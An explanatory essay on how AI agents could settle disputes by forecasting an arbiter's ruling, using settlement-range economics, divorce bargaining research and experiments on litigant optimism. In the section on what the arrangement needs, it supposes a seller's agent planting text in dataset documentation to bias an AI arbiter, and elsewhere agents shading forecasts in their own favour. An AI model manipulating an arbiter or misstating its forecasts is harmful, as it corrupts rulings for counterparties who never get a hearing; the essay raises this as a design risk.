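# Settling disputes between AI agents by predicting an arbiter's ruling

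## What does it mean to settle a dispute by predicting the arbiter?

To settle a dispute by predicting the arbiter, the two sides estimate what a decision-maker they both accept would order if it heard the case, then agree on terms close to that estimate without a hearing. Lawyers do something like this when they advise a client to take an offer. The same method may suit AI systems that buy, sell and sign contracts for people, because many of their disputes will be over deals too small or too quick for a court.

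Suppose one AI system buys a dataset from another for 10,000 dollars. The buyer's system finds wrong labels on many of the records, calls the dataset defective and demands a full refund. The seller's system refuses, replying that the error rate is within what the listing promised. Both systems are agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such systems may affect markets, defines an agent as an autonomous system that perceives, reasons and acts on behalf of a human principal. A principal can also be an organisation, and here the principals are the two companies whose money is at stake. The buyer's side is the claimant because it demands something, and the seller's side is the respondent.

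Both companies trust the same arbiter, whoever they have accepted to decide the dispute. This could be a court, a human arbitrator, a panel, or perhaps another AI system. The arbiter's decision is the ruling, and sending the arbiter the case is a referral, which takes both sides time and money. Before either agent refers the case, the two can ask what the ruling would probably be. Their predicted ruling might be a 60 percent chance that the arbiter orders a full refund, which they can also state as an expected sum of 6,000 dollars. If the seller pays back 6,000 dollars and the buyer drops the claim, they have a settlement, meaning terms both sides accept without a ruling.

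The arbiter in this example would have ordered all of the refund or none of it, never 6,000 dollars. The settlement follows the average of the possible rulings, which may not match any ruling that anyone would give.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The best-known statement of the idea is in a study of divorce. Legal writers of the 1970s mostly discussed divorce as something that courts impose on couples. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, started from the fact that courts seldom did so. They cite estimates that probably less than 10 percent of divorces involved a dispute contested in court, and a study of Connecticut courts in which the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. The couples had worked out the terms themselves, and the judge simply approved them.

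On their account the law still matters to those couples, because each spouse can hold out for what a court would order if talks failed. They call this a bargaining endowment, and they illustrate it with a deliberately crude rule under which mothers always get custody and fathers get two weekends a month. Neither parent would then sign anything worse for them than the court's order. But the agreed terms can be quite different from that order, because a father who wants more time with the child may offer money for it, and a mother who finds full custody a burden may even pay him to take some of it on.

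A change in the rule also changes the settlements of people who never go to court. Mnookin and Kornhauser reasoned that when courts stopped favouring mothers, fathers as a class gained bargaining power, and that some might use it to pay less support instead of seeing more of their children. Mnookin (1985) later went further in *Divorce Bargaining*, arguing that the legal system mainly affects the many couples who stay out of court and has much less effect on the few who contest a case.

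Mnookin and Kornhauser list five factors, one of which is the legal endowment. The others are what the parents want, which may include altruism or spite; uncertainty about the court's decision, together with each side's attitude to risk; the costs of bargaining and litigating, and who can better bear them; and strategic behaviour, such as threats, bluffs and inflated claims about one's chances.

Uncertainty about a ruling can hurt the party less willing to gamble, even when the standard is neutral. Two child custody standards, both neutral between the sexes, show how. Under a joint-custody rule, both parents know in advance that each will get half the child's time. Under the standard of "the best interests of the child", each may have an even chance of winning nearly all of it. A parent who dreads losing will accept less than half to avoid that gamble. Similarly, in the dataset dispute, a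 60 percent chance of 10,000 dollars is worth less to a firm that needs the money for this month's wages than to one that has a thousand such claims and can count on the average.

Court costs, by contrast, encourage agreement. Mnookin and Kornhauser imagine a couple with 10,000 dollars' worth of stock to divide, where a court hearing would cost each spouse 1,000 dollars. If the court is certain to split the stock evenly, each spouse ends up with 4,000 dollars after a hearing and 5,000 dollars without one. The husband might threaten to sue unless his wife accepts 4,500 dollars. But she can see that suing would leave him with only 4,000 dollars, so she has no reason to believe him unless she thinks he is acting from spite. A reliable prediction therefore helps the spouses recognize empty threats as well as find a fair figure. The article lists several reasons why some couples still end up in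 court: spite, distaste for dealing with the other side, bluffs that go too far, over-optimism about winning, and things that can't be divided.

Mnookin and Kornhauser wrote that no existing theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions of how a legal rule would alter outcomes, and they offered their own five factors as something short of a theory. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, treats the law's influence on negotiation as an open question. It hypothesizes that the influence depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers take part, and what informational networks they use. The mechanism seems right, since a ruling can only shape someone's bargaining if they have some idea what it would be. Mnookin and Kornhauser observed that under vague standards a person may need a lawyer just to learn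 what his bargaining chips are. Agents that can easily get a decent forecast might fit their account better than the spouses it was written for.

### Advice, default or replacement

People who propose settling disputes by prediction can mean any of at least three arrangements, which differ a good deal in how accurate the prediction must be and how much the parties must trust the arbiter.

In the mildest version, the prediction is only advice, and each side does what it likes with its forecast. The law firm Dechert reported in April 2026 that the American Arbitration Association would open a simulator in June to generate simulated decisions for some commercial and construction disputes. Lawyers have always offered their clients a rougher version of this service. A fairly inaccurate forecast can still help if its user knows how inaccurate it is. Advice also requires very little trust in the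 arbiter, because a company that thinks the arbiter has poor judgment may still want to know how the arbiter will rule. The weakness is that nothing reconciles the two sides' forecasts. If the buyer's adviser puts the chance of a refund at 80 percent and the seller's adviser puts it at 40, the advice may have left the two sides further from agreement than they were before.

A prediction can also serve as a default that binds both sides unless one of them objects. In the dataset case, 6,000 dollars would go back to the buyer after a set period, unless either agent objected before then and sent the case to the arbiter. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* has a similar design one step later in the process, where an AI adjudicator's decision stands unless a party pays to have it reconsidered. Both sides now need the same prediction, but it doesn't have to be exact.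 If objecting costs 1,000 dollars, a party that cares only about the money won't object to an error of 500 dollars but probably will object to an error of 3,000. A default therefore favors well-equipped parties over poor or inattentive ones, because each side must be able to notice a mistake and pay to contest it. It also requires more trust than advice does, because both sides must believe that the arbiter will take the case if asked and decide it fairly.

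The most ambitious arrangement replaces the ruling with a prediction of it. *Trial by Market* (Abramowicz, 2005), a law professor's thought experiment, considers handing adjudication to an information market, in which traders profit by forecasting the decision correctly. Under random referral, some cases chosen by lot would still go to an ordinary trial. Traders cannot know which ones, so they have reason to forecast every case as if a judge would hear it. Abramowicz thinks the method may be cheaper than paying judges for accuracy where the relevant information is widely scattered, or where a government cannot practically hire enough judges for a large group of cases. Disputes between AI agents could well be such a group.

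Cost was part of the motive from early on. According to Pacific Standard's *Can You Run a Government With Prediction Markets?*, a review of Abramowicz's book *Predictocracy*, he holds that litigation is expensive largely because valuing and negotiating a lawsuit is expensive, and he proposes a subsidised market on what a randomly selected judge or jury would decide. Abramowicz (2008), in *Why Normative Markets?*, argues that when traders don't know who will decide, they have to forecast the whole pool of possible deciders, so one judge's quirks count for less. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a small experiment by a blockchain arbitration project and traces the experiment's design to "distilled human judgement", a proposal that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published in 2024. Under that proposal, markets predict what a slow and trusted process would decide,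 and most of the time nobody runs the process.

Replacement has by far the strictest requirements. A party who thinks the forecast is wrong can no longer force a hearing, so forecasts must be right on average and unbiased towards any kind of party. The parties can check this only by looking at the cases sent to the arbiter at random. They must trust the arbiter's judgment, the forecasters and the lottery, and they must also agree on how to turn a forecast into a payment. If a buyer claims a refund of 10,000 dollars and the forecast gives a 60 percent chance of success, the buyer could receive 6,000 dollars, or the full 10,000 because the buyer would more likely than not have won.

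For two agents that share one dataset, the default seems the most sensible of the three options. It settles most disputes without a hearing, which advice may not do, and unlike replacement, it still lets each principal take a dispute to the arbiter.

### How agents differ from human litigants

The most obvious difference between predicting a ruling and obtaining one is speed. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a Google DeepMind policy researcher writing in a personal capacity, expects a person's agent to negotiate, calculate, verify and monitor in a split second. Human arbiters will not keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, recommends naming arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance for high-value commitments, but acknowledges that contesting a deal this way works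 "only at human speed". A prediction can close most of that gap because it takes seconds, even when the ruling itself would take weeks.

The sums can also be tiny. Krier describes agents haggling over fractions of a cent, and suggests that legal work costing 10,000 dollars today might one day cost pennies in computing. If that holds for arbitration too, disputes that no human would bother to pursue become worth settling properly. If hearings still cost what they do now, a threat to refer a 40-dollar dispute won't be credible. Krier grants that enforcing an agreement may sometimes cost more than the agreement is worth, and hopes that reputation systems and automated escrow will solve this problem. In escrow, a neutral party holds the money until the conditions for its release are met. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting, but also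 to cause congestion. That could happen in arbitration, because weak claims are worth filing when filing costs nothing.

Krier thinks that many agents will derive from a few common models, so two opposing agents may also share an underlying model. Two copies of one model, given the same contract and the same sample of records, should make similar forecasts, which would remove some of the over-optimism that sends human litigants to court. But they would also share mistakes, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two lawyers from different firms.

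Conduct is also easier to check in software than in people. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) presents a system in which a gate requires a proof before executing any action an agent requests, so the contract's limits hold even if the agent is malicious and nobody can inspect its reasoning. The system can withhold payment until the seller's agent proves that it has completed the work, then release the money without waiting for the buyer's approval. For the dataset, such a proof could establish that the file arrived with the promised number of rows, but it could establish that the labels are good enough only if the contract gave a measurable error rate. If the contract just promises "high-quality labels", the arbiter still has to judge whether the labels meet that standard.

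Agents are worse placed than people in one respect, because under existing US law they cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and concludes that self-executing code that holds the money in escrow should replace the court. That conclusion is too hasty for a case like the dataset, where each agent acts for a company and one company can sue the other. It has more force when the principal is hard to find. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that agents which people can start and terminate at will may have no stable reputation to lose, which would make their promises, including a promise to abide by the predicted ruling, only "cheap talk".

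### What the arrangement needs

To settle, both agents need the same prediction of the ruling, or similar ones. If the buyer's agent expects to receive 8,000 dollars and the seller's expects to pay 4,000, they won't settle just to avoid a hearing that costs each of them 1,000. Asking them for honest forecasts isn't enough, because each gains by shading its forecast in its own favour. One proposed remedy is to make them bet against each other on the ruling.

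The threat of referring the dispute to the arbiter must also be credible. *Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982) models pretrial bargaining as a game that ends in either settlement or trial, with courts that "stand ready to step from the shadows" if the parties cannot agree. That readiness matters more than the number of trials. A seller's agent that knows the arbiter has a two-year backlog, or that the buyer cannot afford the fee, can ignore even a 90 percent forecast against it. The arbiter's order must also be enforceable. Krier, though hopeful about private bargaining, insists on a neutral arbiter with the power to enforce what agents have agreed. Delay also favours the seller, who already has the 10,000 dollars. Holding the money in escrow from the start would remove that advantage.

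Finally, the arbiter has to resist manipulation. Suppose the seller's agent can plant a passage in the dataset's documentation that biases an AI arbiter towards sellers. An honest forecaster must include that bias in the forecast, because the forecast is about what the arbiter would do, whether or not it would be right. The refund shrinks in this dispute and every similar one, with no hearing at which someone might notice the planted passage. Mnookin found that the law mainly affected couples who never went to court, and a corrupted arbiter would likewise do most of its harm in disputes it never hears.

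## How does the expected ruling set the terms of a settlement?

The 6,000-dollar settlement in the dataset dispute left out the cost of a hearing. With that cost included, the expected ruling produces a range of sums that both companies would prefer to a hearing, and they still have to agree on one.

Economists first worked this out for courts. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes 1974, reprinted from a 1971 article) starts with prosecutors and defendants bargaining over guilty pleas and extends the analysis to civil claims in an appendix. John Gould and others developed the civil version over the next decade.

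Let J be the sum claimed and p the probability that the arbiter awards it. A hearing costs the claimant cP and the respondent cD (the letters stand for plaintiff and defendant). Suppose that each side pays its own costs whoever wins, as is usual in American courts, and that each cares only about the average amount of money it ends up with. A claimant who goes to the arbiter collects J with probability p and pays cP in any event, so a hearing is worth pJ − cP to the claimant, who should refuse anything less. The respondent expects to lose pJ and to pay cD as well, and should therefore pay anything up to pJ + cD to avoid the hearing. The settlement range runs

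from pJ − cP to pJ + cD.

Its width is cP + cD, which is the money the two sides save by not having a hearing.

In the dataset dispute, J is 10,000 dollars and p is 0.6. If a hearing would cost the buyer 800 dollars and the seller 1,200, the settlement range runs from 5,200 to 7,200 dollars. If they settle at 6,500, for example, the buyer ends up 1,300 dollars better off than it would be on average after a hearing, and the seller 700 dollars better off.

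The range also depends on a credible threat of referral. In *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (Shavell, 1981), the plaintiff sues only if the expected award at least covers the plaintiff's legal costs. By that test, the dataset buyer's threat is not credible if its chance of winning is below 8 percent.

### Where in the range

Landes thought the exact sum would depend on the relative bargaining strength of the parties, and Shavell left it outside his model. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, which is mainly about who would pay for a forecast of a trial, uses the Nash bargaining solution. This picks the sum that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from settling. For a settlement s in the dataset dispute, the product is (s − 5,200)(7,200 − s), which is largest at 6,200. When both sides care only about average money, the solution always splits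 the saving evenly, and the settlement is

pJ + (cD − cP)/2.

The even split is an assumption about bargaining, and a tougher negotiator could do better. A buyer's agent that held out for 80 percent of the saving would get 6,800.

The second term of the formula does not depend on the merits of the claim. Suppose the seller is a large marketplace whose legal department can handle a hearing for 200 dollars, while the buyer is a small firm that would spend 3,000. The labels are as bad as before and the chance of a refund is still 60 percent, but the settlement range now runs from 3,000 to 6,200 dollars. An even split gives the buyer 4,600 dollars, 1,600 less than in the first example.

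Each side also has a reason to make the dispute expensive for the other. Every extra dollar the buyer would have to spend at a hearing lowers the settlement by 50 cents. If the seller's agent can credibly threaten to submit 40,000 pages of server logs at almost no cost to itself, the seller pays less, even though nobody reads the logs.

Agents could avoid this by agreeing in advance to settle at pJ. If they share a forecast, that sum is always inside the range, because each side saves its own costs. The side with the cheaper lawyers would give something up, so the rule is probably easier to adopt before a dispute arises, when neither company knows which of them will make the claim.

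### When the forecasts differ

Now let pP be the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and pD the respondent's estimate of the same chance. The claimant wants at least pP·J − cP, and the respondent will pay at most pD·J + cD. A settlement range exists only if the first figure is no larger than the second, which means

(pP − pD)J ≤ cP + cD.

If the buyer's agent puts the buyer's chance of winning at 0.75 and the seller's agent puts it at 0.5, the buyer wants at least 6,700 dollars and the seller will pay at most 6,200. The dispute goes to the arbiter because their expected awards are 2,500 dollars apart and a settlement would save the two sides only 2,000 in total.

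Hearings result from the claimant rating its chance of winning higher than the respondent does, not from the strength of the claim alone. If both agents put the chance at 95 percent, they settle at about 9,700 dollars. Agreement is easier still when each agent is pessimistic about its own case. If the buyer puts its chance of winning at 50 percent and the seller puts the buyer's chance at 75 percent, they can settle anywhere from 4,200 to 8,700 dollars.

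When a range exists, the even split uses the average of the two forecasts, and the settlement becomes (pP + pD)J/2 + (cD − cP)/2. An agent can therefore gain by exaggerating its forecast. If both agents believe 0.6, but the buyer's agent convinces the seller's that it believes 0.7, the settlement rises by 500 dollars. If both agents exaggerate, their stated forecasts can leave no range for settlement even when their real forecasts would.

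Larger claims are harder to settle, other things equal. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, showed that when the two sides are optimistic enough for a trial to be possible, raising the stakes always makes a trial more likely. With hearing costs of 2,000 dollars, agents that disagree by 25 percentage points can settle a claim for 8,000 dollars or less. For a claim of 100,000 dollars, a gap of just over 2 points prevents settlement. Costs usually rise with the stakes too, which favors settlement, and Posner warned that treating the two as independent was a simplification.

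He also estimated how far better information might raise the settlement rate. In his example the stakes are 1,000 dollars, a trial costs the two sides together 100 dollars more than a settlement, and each side's estimates are spread symmetrically around a true chance of one half. About 69 percent of the cases settle. When he narrowed the spread to represent better information, the rate rose to 80 percent, even though this corrected as many pessimists as optimists. The figures are invented, but the reason for the rise is general. Pessimists were going to settle anyway, so correcting them prevents few settlements, while correcting optimists creates new ones.

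### When the loser pays

Many courts outside the United States make the losing side pay both sides' costs. The claimant then expects to win pP·J and, with probability 1 − pP, to pay the whole bill of cP + cD. A hearing is worth pP·J − (1 − pP)(cP + cD) to the claimant. The respondent expects it to cost pD(J + cP + cD). Setting the first no larger than the second and collecting terms gives

(pP − pD)J ≤ (1 − pP + pD)(cP + cD).

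Shavell derived the same condition in his appendix, and Thompson (2024) rearranges it in *AI and the law*. Gans's working paper gives the factor on the right as 1 − pP − pD, which doesn't follow from the payoffs he states. If both sides thought the claimant had a 0.6 chance of winning, that factor would be negative and they could never settle, although they agree completely. Under his payoffs, the claimant would accept as little as 5,200 dollars and the respondent would pay up to 7,200, so they could settle. His broader point, that optimistic parties find it harder to settle when the loser pays, still holds with the corrected factor.

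Suppose the buyer's agent puts the buyer's chance of winning at 0.70 and the seller's agent puts it at 0.52, so their expected awards are 1,800 dollars apart. If each side pays its own costs, the buyer wants at least 6,200 dollars and the seller will pay up to 6,400, so they can settle. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the buyer wants at least 6,400 and the seller will pay no more than 6,240, so the dispute goes to the arbiter. The hearing still costs 2,000 dollars, but the buyer expects to pay only 600 of it and the seller 1,040. Their combined expected cost of 1,640 dollars is less than the 1,800-dollar gap between their expected awards. Shavell gives a similar case with beliefs of 72 and 50 percent and costs of 2,500 dollars, which settles under the American rule and goes to trial under the British one.

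If the two forecasts agree, the cost rule affects where the settlement range lies but not whether one exists. When the loser pays both sides' costs, an even split of the range is pJ + (p − ½)(cP + cD), so claims with a better than even chance of winning settle for more than their expected award, and those with a worse chance settle for less. At a 90 percent chance, the dataset buyer would get 9,800 dollars, compared with 9,200 if each side paid its own costs. At 20 percent, the buyer would get 1,400 instead of 2,200.

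A loser-pays rule also discourages weak claims. The dataset buyer would need about a 17 percent chance of winning to make going to the arbiter worthwhile, compared with 8 percent when each side pays its own costs. The rule may therefore lead to fewer disputes but make the remaining ones harder to settle.

Posner was more optimistic about settlement under this rule. He calculated that it would not change the condition for a trial, but he assumed that the two sides agree on average about the plaintiff's chances. He then gave two reasons to expect more settlements. The rule raises the stakes for people who dislike risk, and it penalises wrong guesses, which should make people guess more carefully. Both reasons seem plausible for human litigants. Shavell's result is the better starting point for disputes in danger of reaching the arbiter, because those are the ones in which the two sides' forecasts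 differ.

### What risk aversion does

Economists call a party risk averse if it will accept less to avoid a gamble, as Mnookin and Kornhauser's parent does for fear of losing custody. Shavell modelled this with a plaintiff who has 5,000 dollars and values wealth by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose the dataset buyer also starts with 5,000 dollars and values wealth the same way. After a hearing the buyer would have 14,200 dollars with probability 0.6 and 4,200 otherwise. The average of the two square roots, weighted by probability, is about 97.4, the square root of roughly 9,490. Subtracting the initial 5,000 dollars, the buyer would accept a settlement as low as about 4,490, whereas a buyer indifferent to risk would refuse anything below 5,200.

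The range is now wider, so settlement is more likely, but the buyer receives less. If the seller is indifferent to risk, the Nash solution falls from 6,200 dollars to about 5,820, which is less than the expected award even though the seller has the higher hearing costs.

Risk aversion favors settlement more strongly when the loser pays both sides' costs, because the buyer's possible outcomes are then 12,000 dollars apart instead of 10,000. Shavell concluded that with enough risk aversion, the loser-pays rule could lead to more settlement after all. Risk aversion is unlikely to have much effect between companies with enough claims for wins and losses to average out, but it could matter a good deal when one agent acts for a large firm and the other for a single person.

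### When arbitration is almost free

Cheaper arbitration helps claimants who could not otherwise afford a hearing, but it also narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, because that range comes from the hearing costs they avoid by settling. The table uses the same 10,000-dollar claim and divides the total hearing cost between buyer and seller in the same proportion as before, with each side paying its own costs.

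| Total cost of a hearing | Range if both forecast 60 percent | Largest gap in forecasts that still allows settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 dollars | 5,200 to 7,200 | 20 percentage points |
| 200 dollars | 5,920 to 6,120 | 2 points |
| 20 dollars | 5,992 to 6,012 | 0.2 points |

At 20 dollars, similar forecasts are no longer good enough, and the agents would need to use the same number. Two honest agents running the same model could easily differ by more than a fifth of a point because one of them phrased the question differently.

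Thompson applies this reasoning to generative AI, arguing that it will make trial lawyers more productive, which will shrink the settlement range and send more disputes to court. He mostly sets aside the possibility that AI will also bring the parties' forecasts closer together. Under the condition for settlement, if the cost of a hearing falls by 90 percent, the gap between forecasts must also fall by 90 percent, or some disputes that used to settle will go to the arbiter. Friedman and Wittman (2003) found that higher trial costs also make trials less likely in a model where each side has private information, so the effect doesn't depend on the parties simply having different opinions.

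Cheaper hearings could change the contracts too. In Thompson's analysis, AI makes detailed contracts cheaper to write, but it also makes vague ones cheaper to dispute later. He expects the first effect to be stronger in fields such as commercial real estate, and the second in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. In the dataset listing, a seller's agent might specify the permitted error rate because doing so takes no time, or leave the phrase "high-quality labels" because an arbiter can decide what it means for a few dollars.

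More hearings need not be bad for the parties. If a hearing costs each side two cents, a failed settlement wastes four cents, and a prediction that costs more than that isn't worth buying. More hearings are a problem when they cost the parties little but cost someone else a lot, as with a human arbiter whose time a platform subsidises. Lower costs can also bring in enough extra cases to outweigh the saving, so making litigation cheaper might raise the total cost of resolving disputes, as Posner pointed out. For example, if the cost of a hearing falls from 2,000 dollars to 1,000 and the share of disputes that reach one rises from 10 percent to 25, the average cost per dispute rises from 200 dollars to 250.

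In ordinary courts, delay discourages trials, much as a fee would. Landes reasoned that if courts were free to use, demand for trials would rise until a queue formed, and the wait would then push claimants towards settling. He compared 86 US district courts, using cases filed in 1957, and found that where the expected wait was 10 percent longer, the share of cases going to trial was about 4 percent lower. An AI arbiter that rules in seconds would have neither a fee nor a queue to encourage settlement.

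Demand for arbitration can far exceed what its designers expect. A US law on surprise medical bills sends payment disputes between insurers and healthcare providers to arbitration, and federal officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year. CMS, the federal health agency that oversees the process, counted 1,186,812 in the first half of 2025, and Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* reports nearly 1.4 million more in the second half. This is weak evidence for the model, because the hearings carry fees and the totals don't show why so many parties chose them, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how rarely an arbiter will have to hear a case.

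One remedy is to charge for referral. Landes noted that a money price for using the courts raises what the defendant will offer and lowers what the plaintiff will accept. A flat fee would make small claims not worth bringing, but agents could agree on a fee proportional to the sum in dispute. If each side must pay 5 percent of the claim to be heard, they can still settle when their forecasts differ by up to 10 points, however little the hearing itself costs. If the loser had to refund the winner's fee, this limit would fall only slightly, to about 9 points, and a party who was right would not have to pay to prove it. With or without the refund, the fee would also discourage parties from going to the arbiter when the forecast is wrong.

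## Why do disputes reach the arbiter at all?

Two sides that expect the same ruling both do better by settling than by paying for a hearing, and most litigants settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) puts the share of American court disputes that end in a trial at around 5 percent. Some researchers explain these trials by optimism about the ruling, and others by facts that one side keeps to itself. A theory of war adds two more causes, promises that nobody can enforce and stakes that nobody can divide. For AI agents, a shared prediction of the ruling would correct optimism but do much less about the other causes.

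### Optimism about one's own case

The best evidence on optimism comes from a series of experiments about a motorcycle accident in Texas. A car hit the motorcyclist from behind at an intersection with poor sight lines, and the motorcyclist wanted $100,000. No witness saw the collision, and the driver had been drinking earlier in the day. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same case file, randomly assigned each to a side, and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded. Opposing pairs then tried to negotiate a settlement.

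Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who later reused the file, report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that students playing the plaintiff guessed an award 14,527 dollars higher on average than students playing the defendant did. The actual award was 30,560 dollars. The paper adds that the "judge" was really an expert who had valued the case, which makes little difference, since both sides were guessing the same number. Pairs whose guesses were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

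That correlation could have another cause, since a stubborn person might both guess high and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this by varying when people learned their side. Some learned it before reading the file, and others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their guesses. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that those who knew their side while reading made more one-sided guesses and failed to settle more often. Nobody saw the other side's guesses, so bluffing can't explain the difference. The researchers had expected it because they thought people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

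The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. They also found that the weight people gave to the legal arguments on each side accounted for the whole effect.

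Babcock and colleagues then tested a remedy on 98 MBA students, using the same accident. Each pair had half an hour to settle and made sealed offers every five minutes. If the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side paid 5,000 dollars in legal fees and went on to the next round. In half the pairs, each side had to list the weaknesses in its own case before negotiating.

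| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sides' guesses | 21,783 dollars | 4,676 dollars |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35 percent | 4 percent |
| Average legal fees | 27,308 dollars | 13,478 dollars |

Simply warning people about the bias had not worked. People who received the warning expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Offering money for accuracy doesn't seem to help either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not change the bias.

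The list of weaknesses may have worked partly because it told students what the researchers wanted. Stark and Milyavsky reproduce the full instruction, which also told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. They cut one sentence as too suggestive and tested the rest on 468 law students acting as counsel. Listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but not in opinions about a fair settlement. Other researchers had already tried the technique on practising lawyers with real cases, where it failed. Those researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case may be harder to correct.

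Experience does not obviously prevent this bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a similar bias among people who negotiated real contracts.

### Why optimism is not enough

Even in the accident experiments, optimism cannot be the whole explanation. Each pair that never settled paid a total of 50,000 dollars in fees, but the guesses in these pairs were only 41,800 dollars apart on average. On those averages, both sides should have expected to gain by settling in the first round. Perhaps they held out for a sum they thought fair, and by the last round they had already spent the fees that an earlier settlement would have saved. Among the students who listed their weaknesses, the gap between two people's guesses was no longer related to how long they took to settle. The exercise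 seems to have changed how they bargained as well as what they predicted.

Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, reached a similar conclusion from labour disputes. They accepted that negotiators are too optimistic. In an experiment where the arbiter had to choose one of two final offers, negotiators on average gave their own offer a 68 percent chance of winning, although the two sides' true chances must average 50 percent. But they doubted that this optimism explained most failed talks, and they tested whether it did.

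Bazerman and Farber compared conventional arbitration, in which the arbiter may award any sum, with final-offer arbitration, in which the arbiter must choose one side's last offer. Negotiators settle more often under final-offer arbitration. If optimism were the main obstacle to settlement, final-offer arbitration should give two sides with identical forecasts a wider range of acceptable settlements, because it takes more optimism to eliminate a wider range. Bazerman and Farber used estimates of how arbitrators decide to calculate the ranges, and found that conventional arbitration had the wider one. They concluded that differing expectations alone could not explain disagreement. However, their test assumes that negotiators are equally optimistic under both procedures. If having to write a final offer makes people forecast more carefully, optimism could still be the main obstacle.

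Lawsuits show how costly it can be to refuse a settlement offer. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examines 2,054 California cases in which both sides rejected an offer and went on to trial or arbitration. It counts a rejection as an error if the ruling was no better than the offer for the side that made the rejection. Plaintiffs made this error in 61.2 percent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made it in 24.3 percent, but at an average cost of $1,140,000.

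This does not show that plaintiffs are worse forecasters, because refusing an offer can be the right choice even when it usually turns out badly. Suppose the dataset buyer has a 20 percent chance of winning 10,000 dollars, a hearing would cost it 800, and the seller offers 500. The buyer should refuse, since a hearing is worth 1,200 dollars on average, yet it will have made an "error" 80 percent of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in California. The figures that Kiser and colleagues give imply an average award of about 536,000 dollars and an average last offer from defendants of about 112,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group gained a great deal by refusing, even though most plaintiffs lost by it.

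The study also leaves out everyone who settled, and they may well have forecast better. Within the sample, the type of case and whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it mattered more than the lawyers' experience. This suggests that much of the error came from rulings that anyone would have struggled to predict, so giving agents a better forecaster may not solve the problem.

### What one side keeps to itself

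A dispute can reach the arbiter even when nobody is optimistic. Bebchuk (1984) showed this with a model, summarised by Landeo, in which the defendant knows how strong the plaintiff's case is and the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes one demand, and the case goes to trial if the defendant refuses.

Suppose the dataset seller ran a private audit of its labels before the sale. If the audit went badly, the buyer has an 80 percent chance of a full refund, because a hearing will probably reveal the results. If it went well, the chance is 40 percent. The buyer knows only that the two results are equally likely, so its forecast is 60 percent, which is correct given what it knows. As before, a hearing costs the buyer 800 dollars and the seller 1,200.

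A seller with a bad audit will pay up to 9,200 dollars to avoid a hearing, and a seller with a good one will pay up to 5,200. The buyer therefore has two sensible demands:

- If it demands 5,200 dollars, the seller accepts either way, and the buyer gets 5,200.
- If it demands 9,200 dollars, a seller with a bad audit pays. A seller with a good audit refuses, and the hearing that follows is worth 3,200 dollars to the buyer. The average of 9,200 and 3,200 is 6,200.

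The buyer does better with the high demand, so half of these disputes go to the arbiter. Economists call this screening, because the demand separates sellers with a strong defence from those with a weak one. If the seller refuses, the buyer can infer that the audit was good, and both sides would gain by settling for, say, 4,000 dollars. But if sellers expected the buyer to settle for less after a refusal, those with bad audits would refuse the high demand too. The buyer therefore has to go to a hearing when a seller refuses, or the demand would not be believable.

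Cheaper hearings make screening more attractive. With the costs above, the buyer prefers the high demand only if the chance of a bad audit is more than one in three. If a hearing instead cost the buyer 80 dollars and the seller 120, the buyer would prefer the high demand whenever that chance exceeded about 5 percent. In Bebchuk's model, too, lower litigation costs make trials more likely, as do larger awards and greater uncertainty about the defendant's position.

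Changing how the agents bargain wouldn't settle every dispute. A procedure that settled them all would have to charge the seller the same sum whatever the audit found, because otherwise a seller with a bad audit would act as if it had a good one. At the lower hearing costs, no single sum works, because a seller with a good audit will pay at most 4,120 dollars and a buyer who can't see the audit wants at least 5,920.

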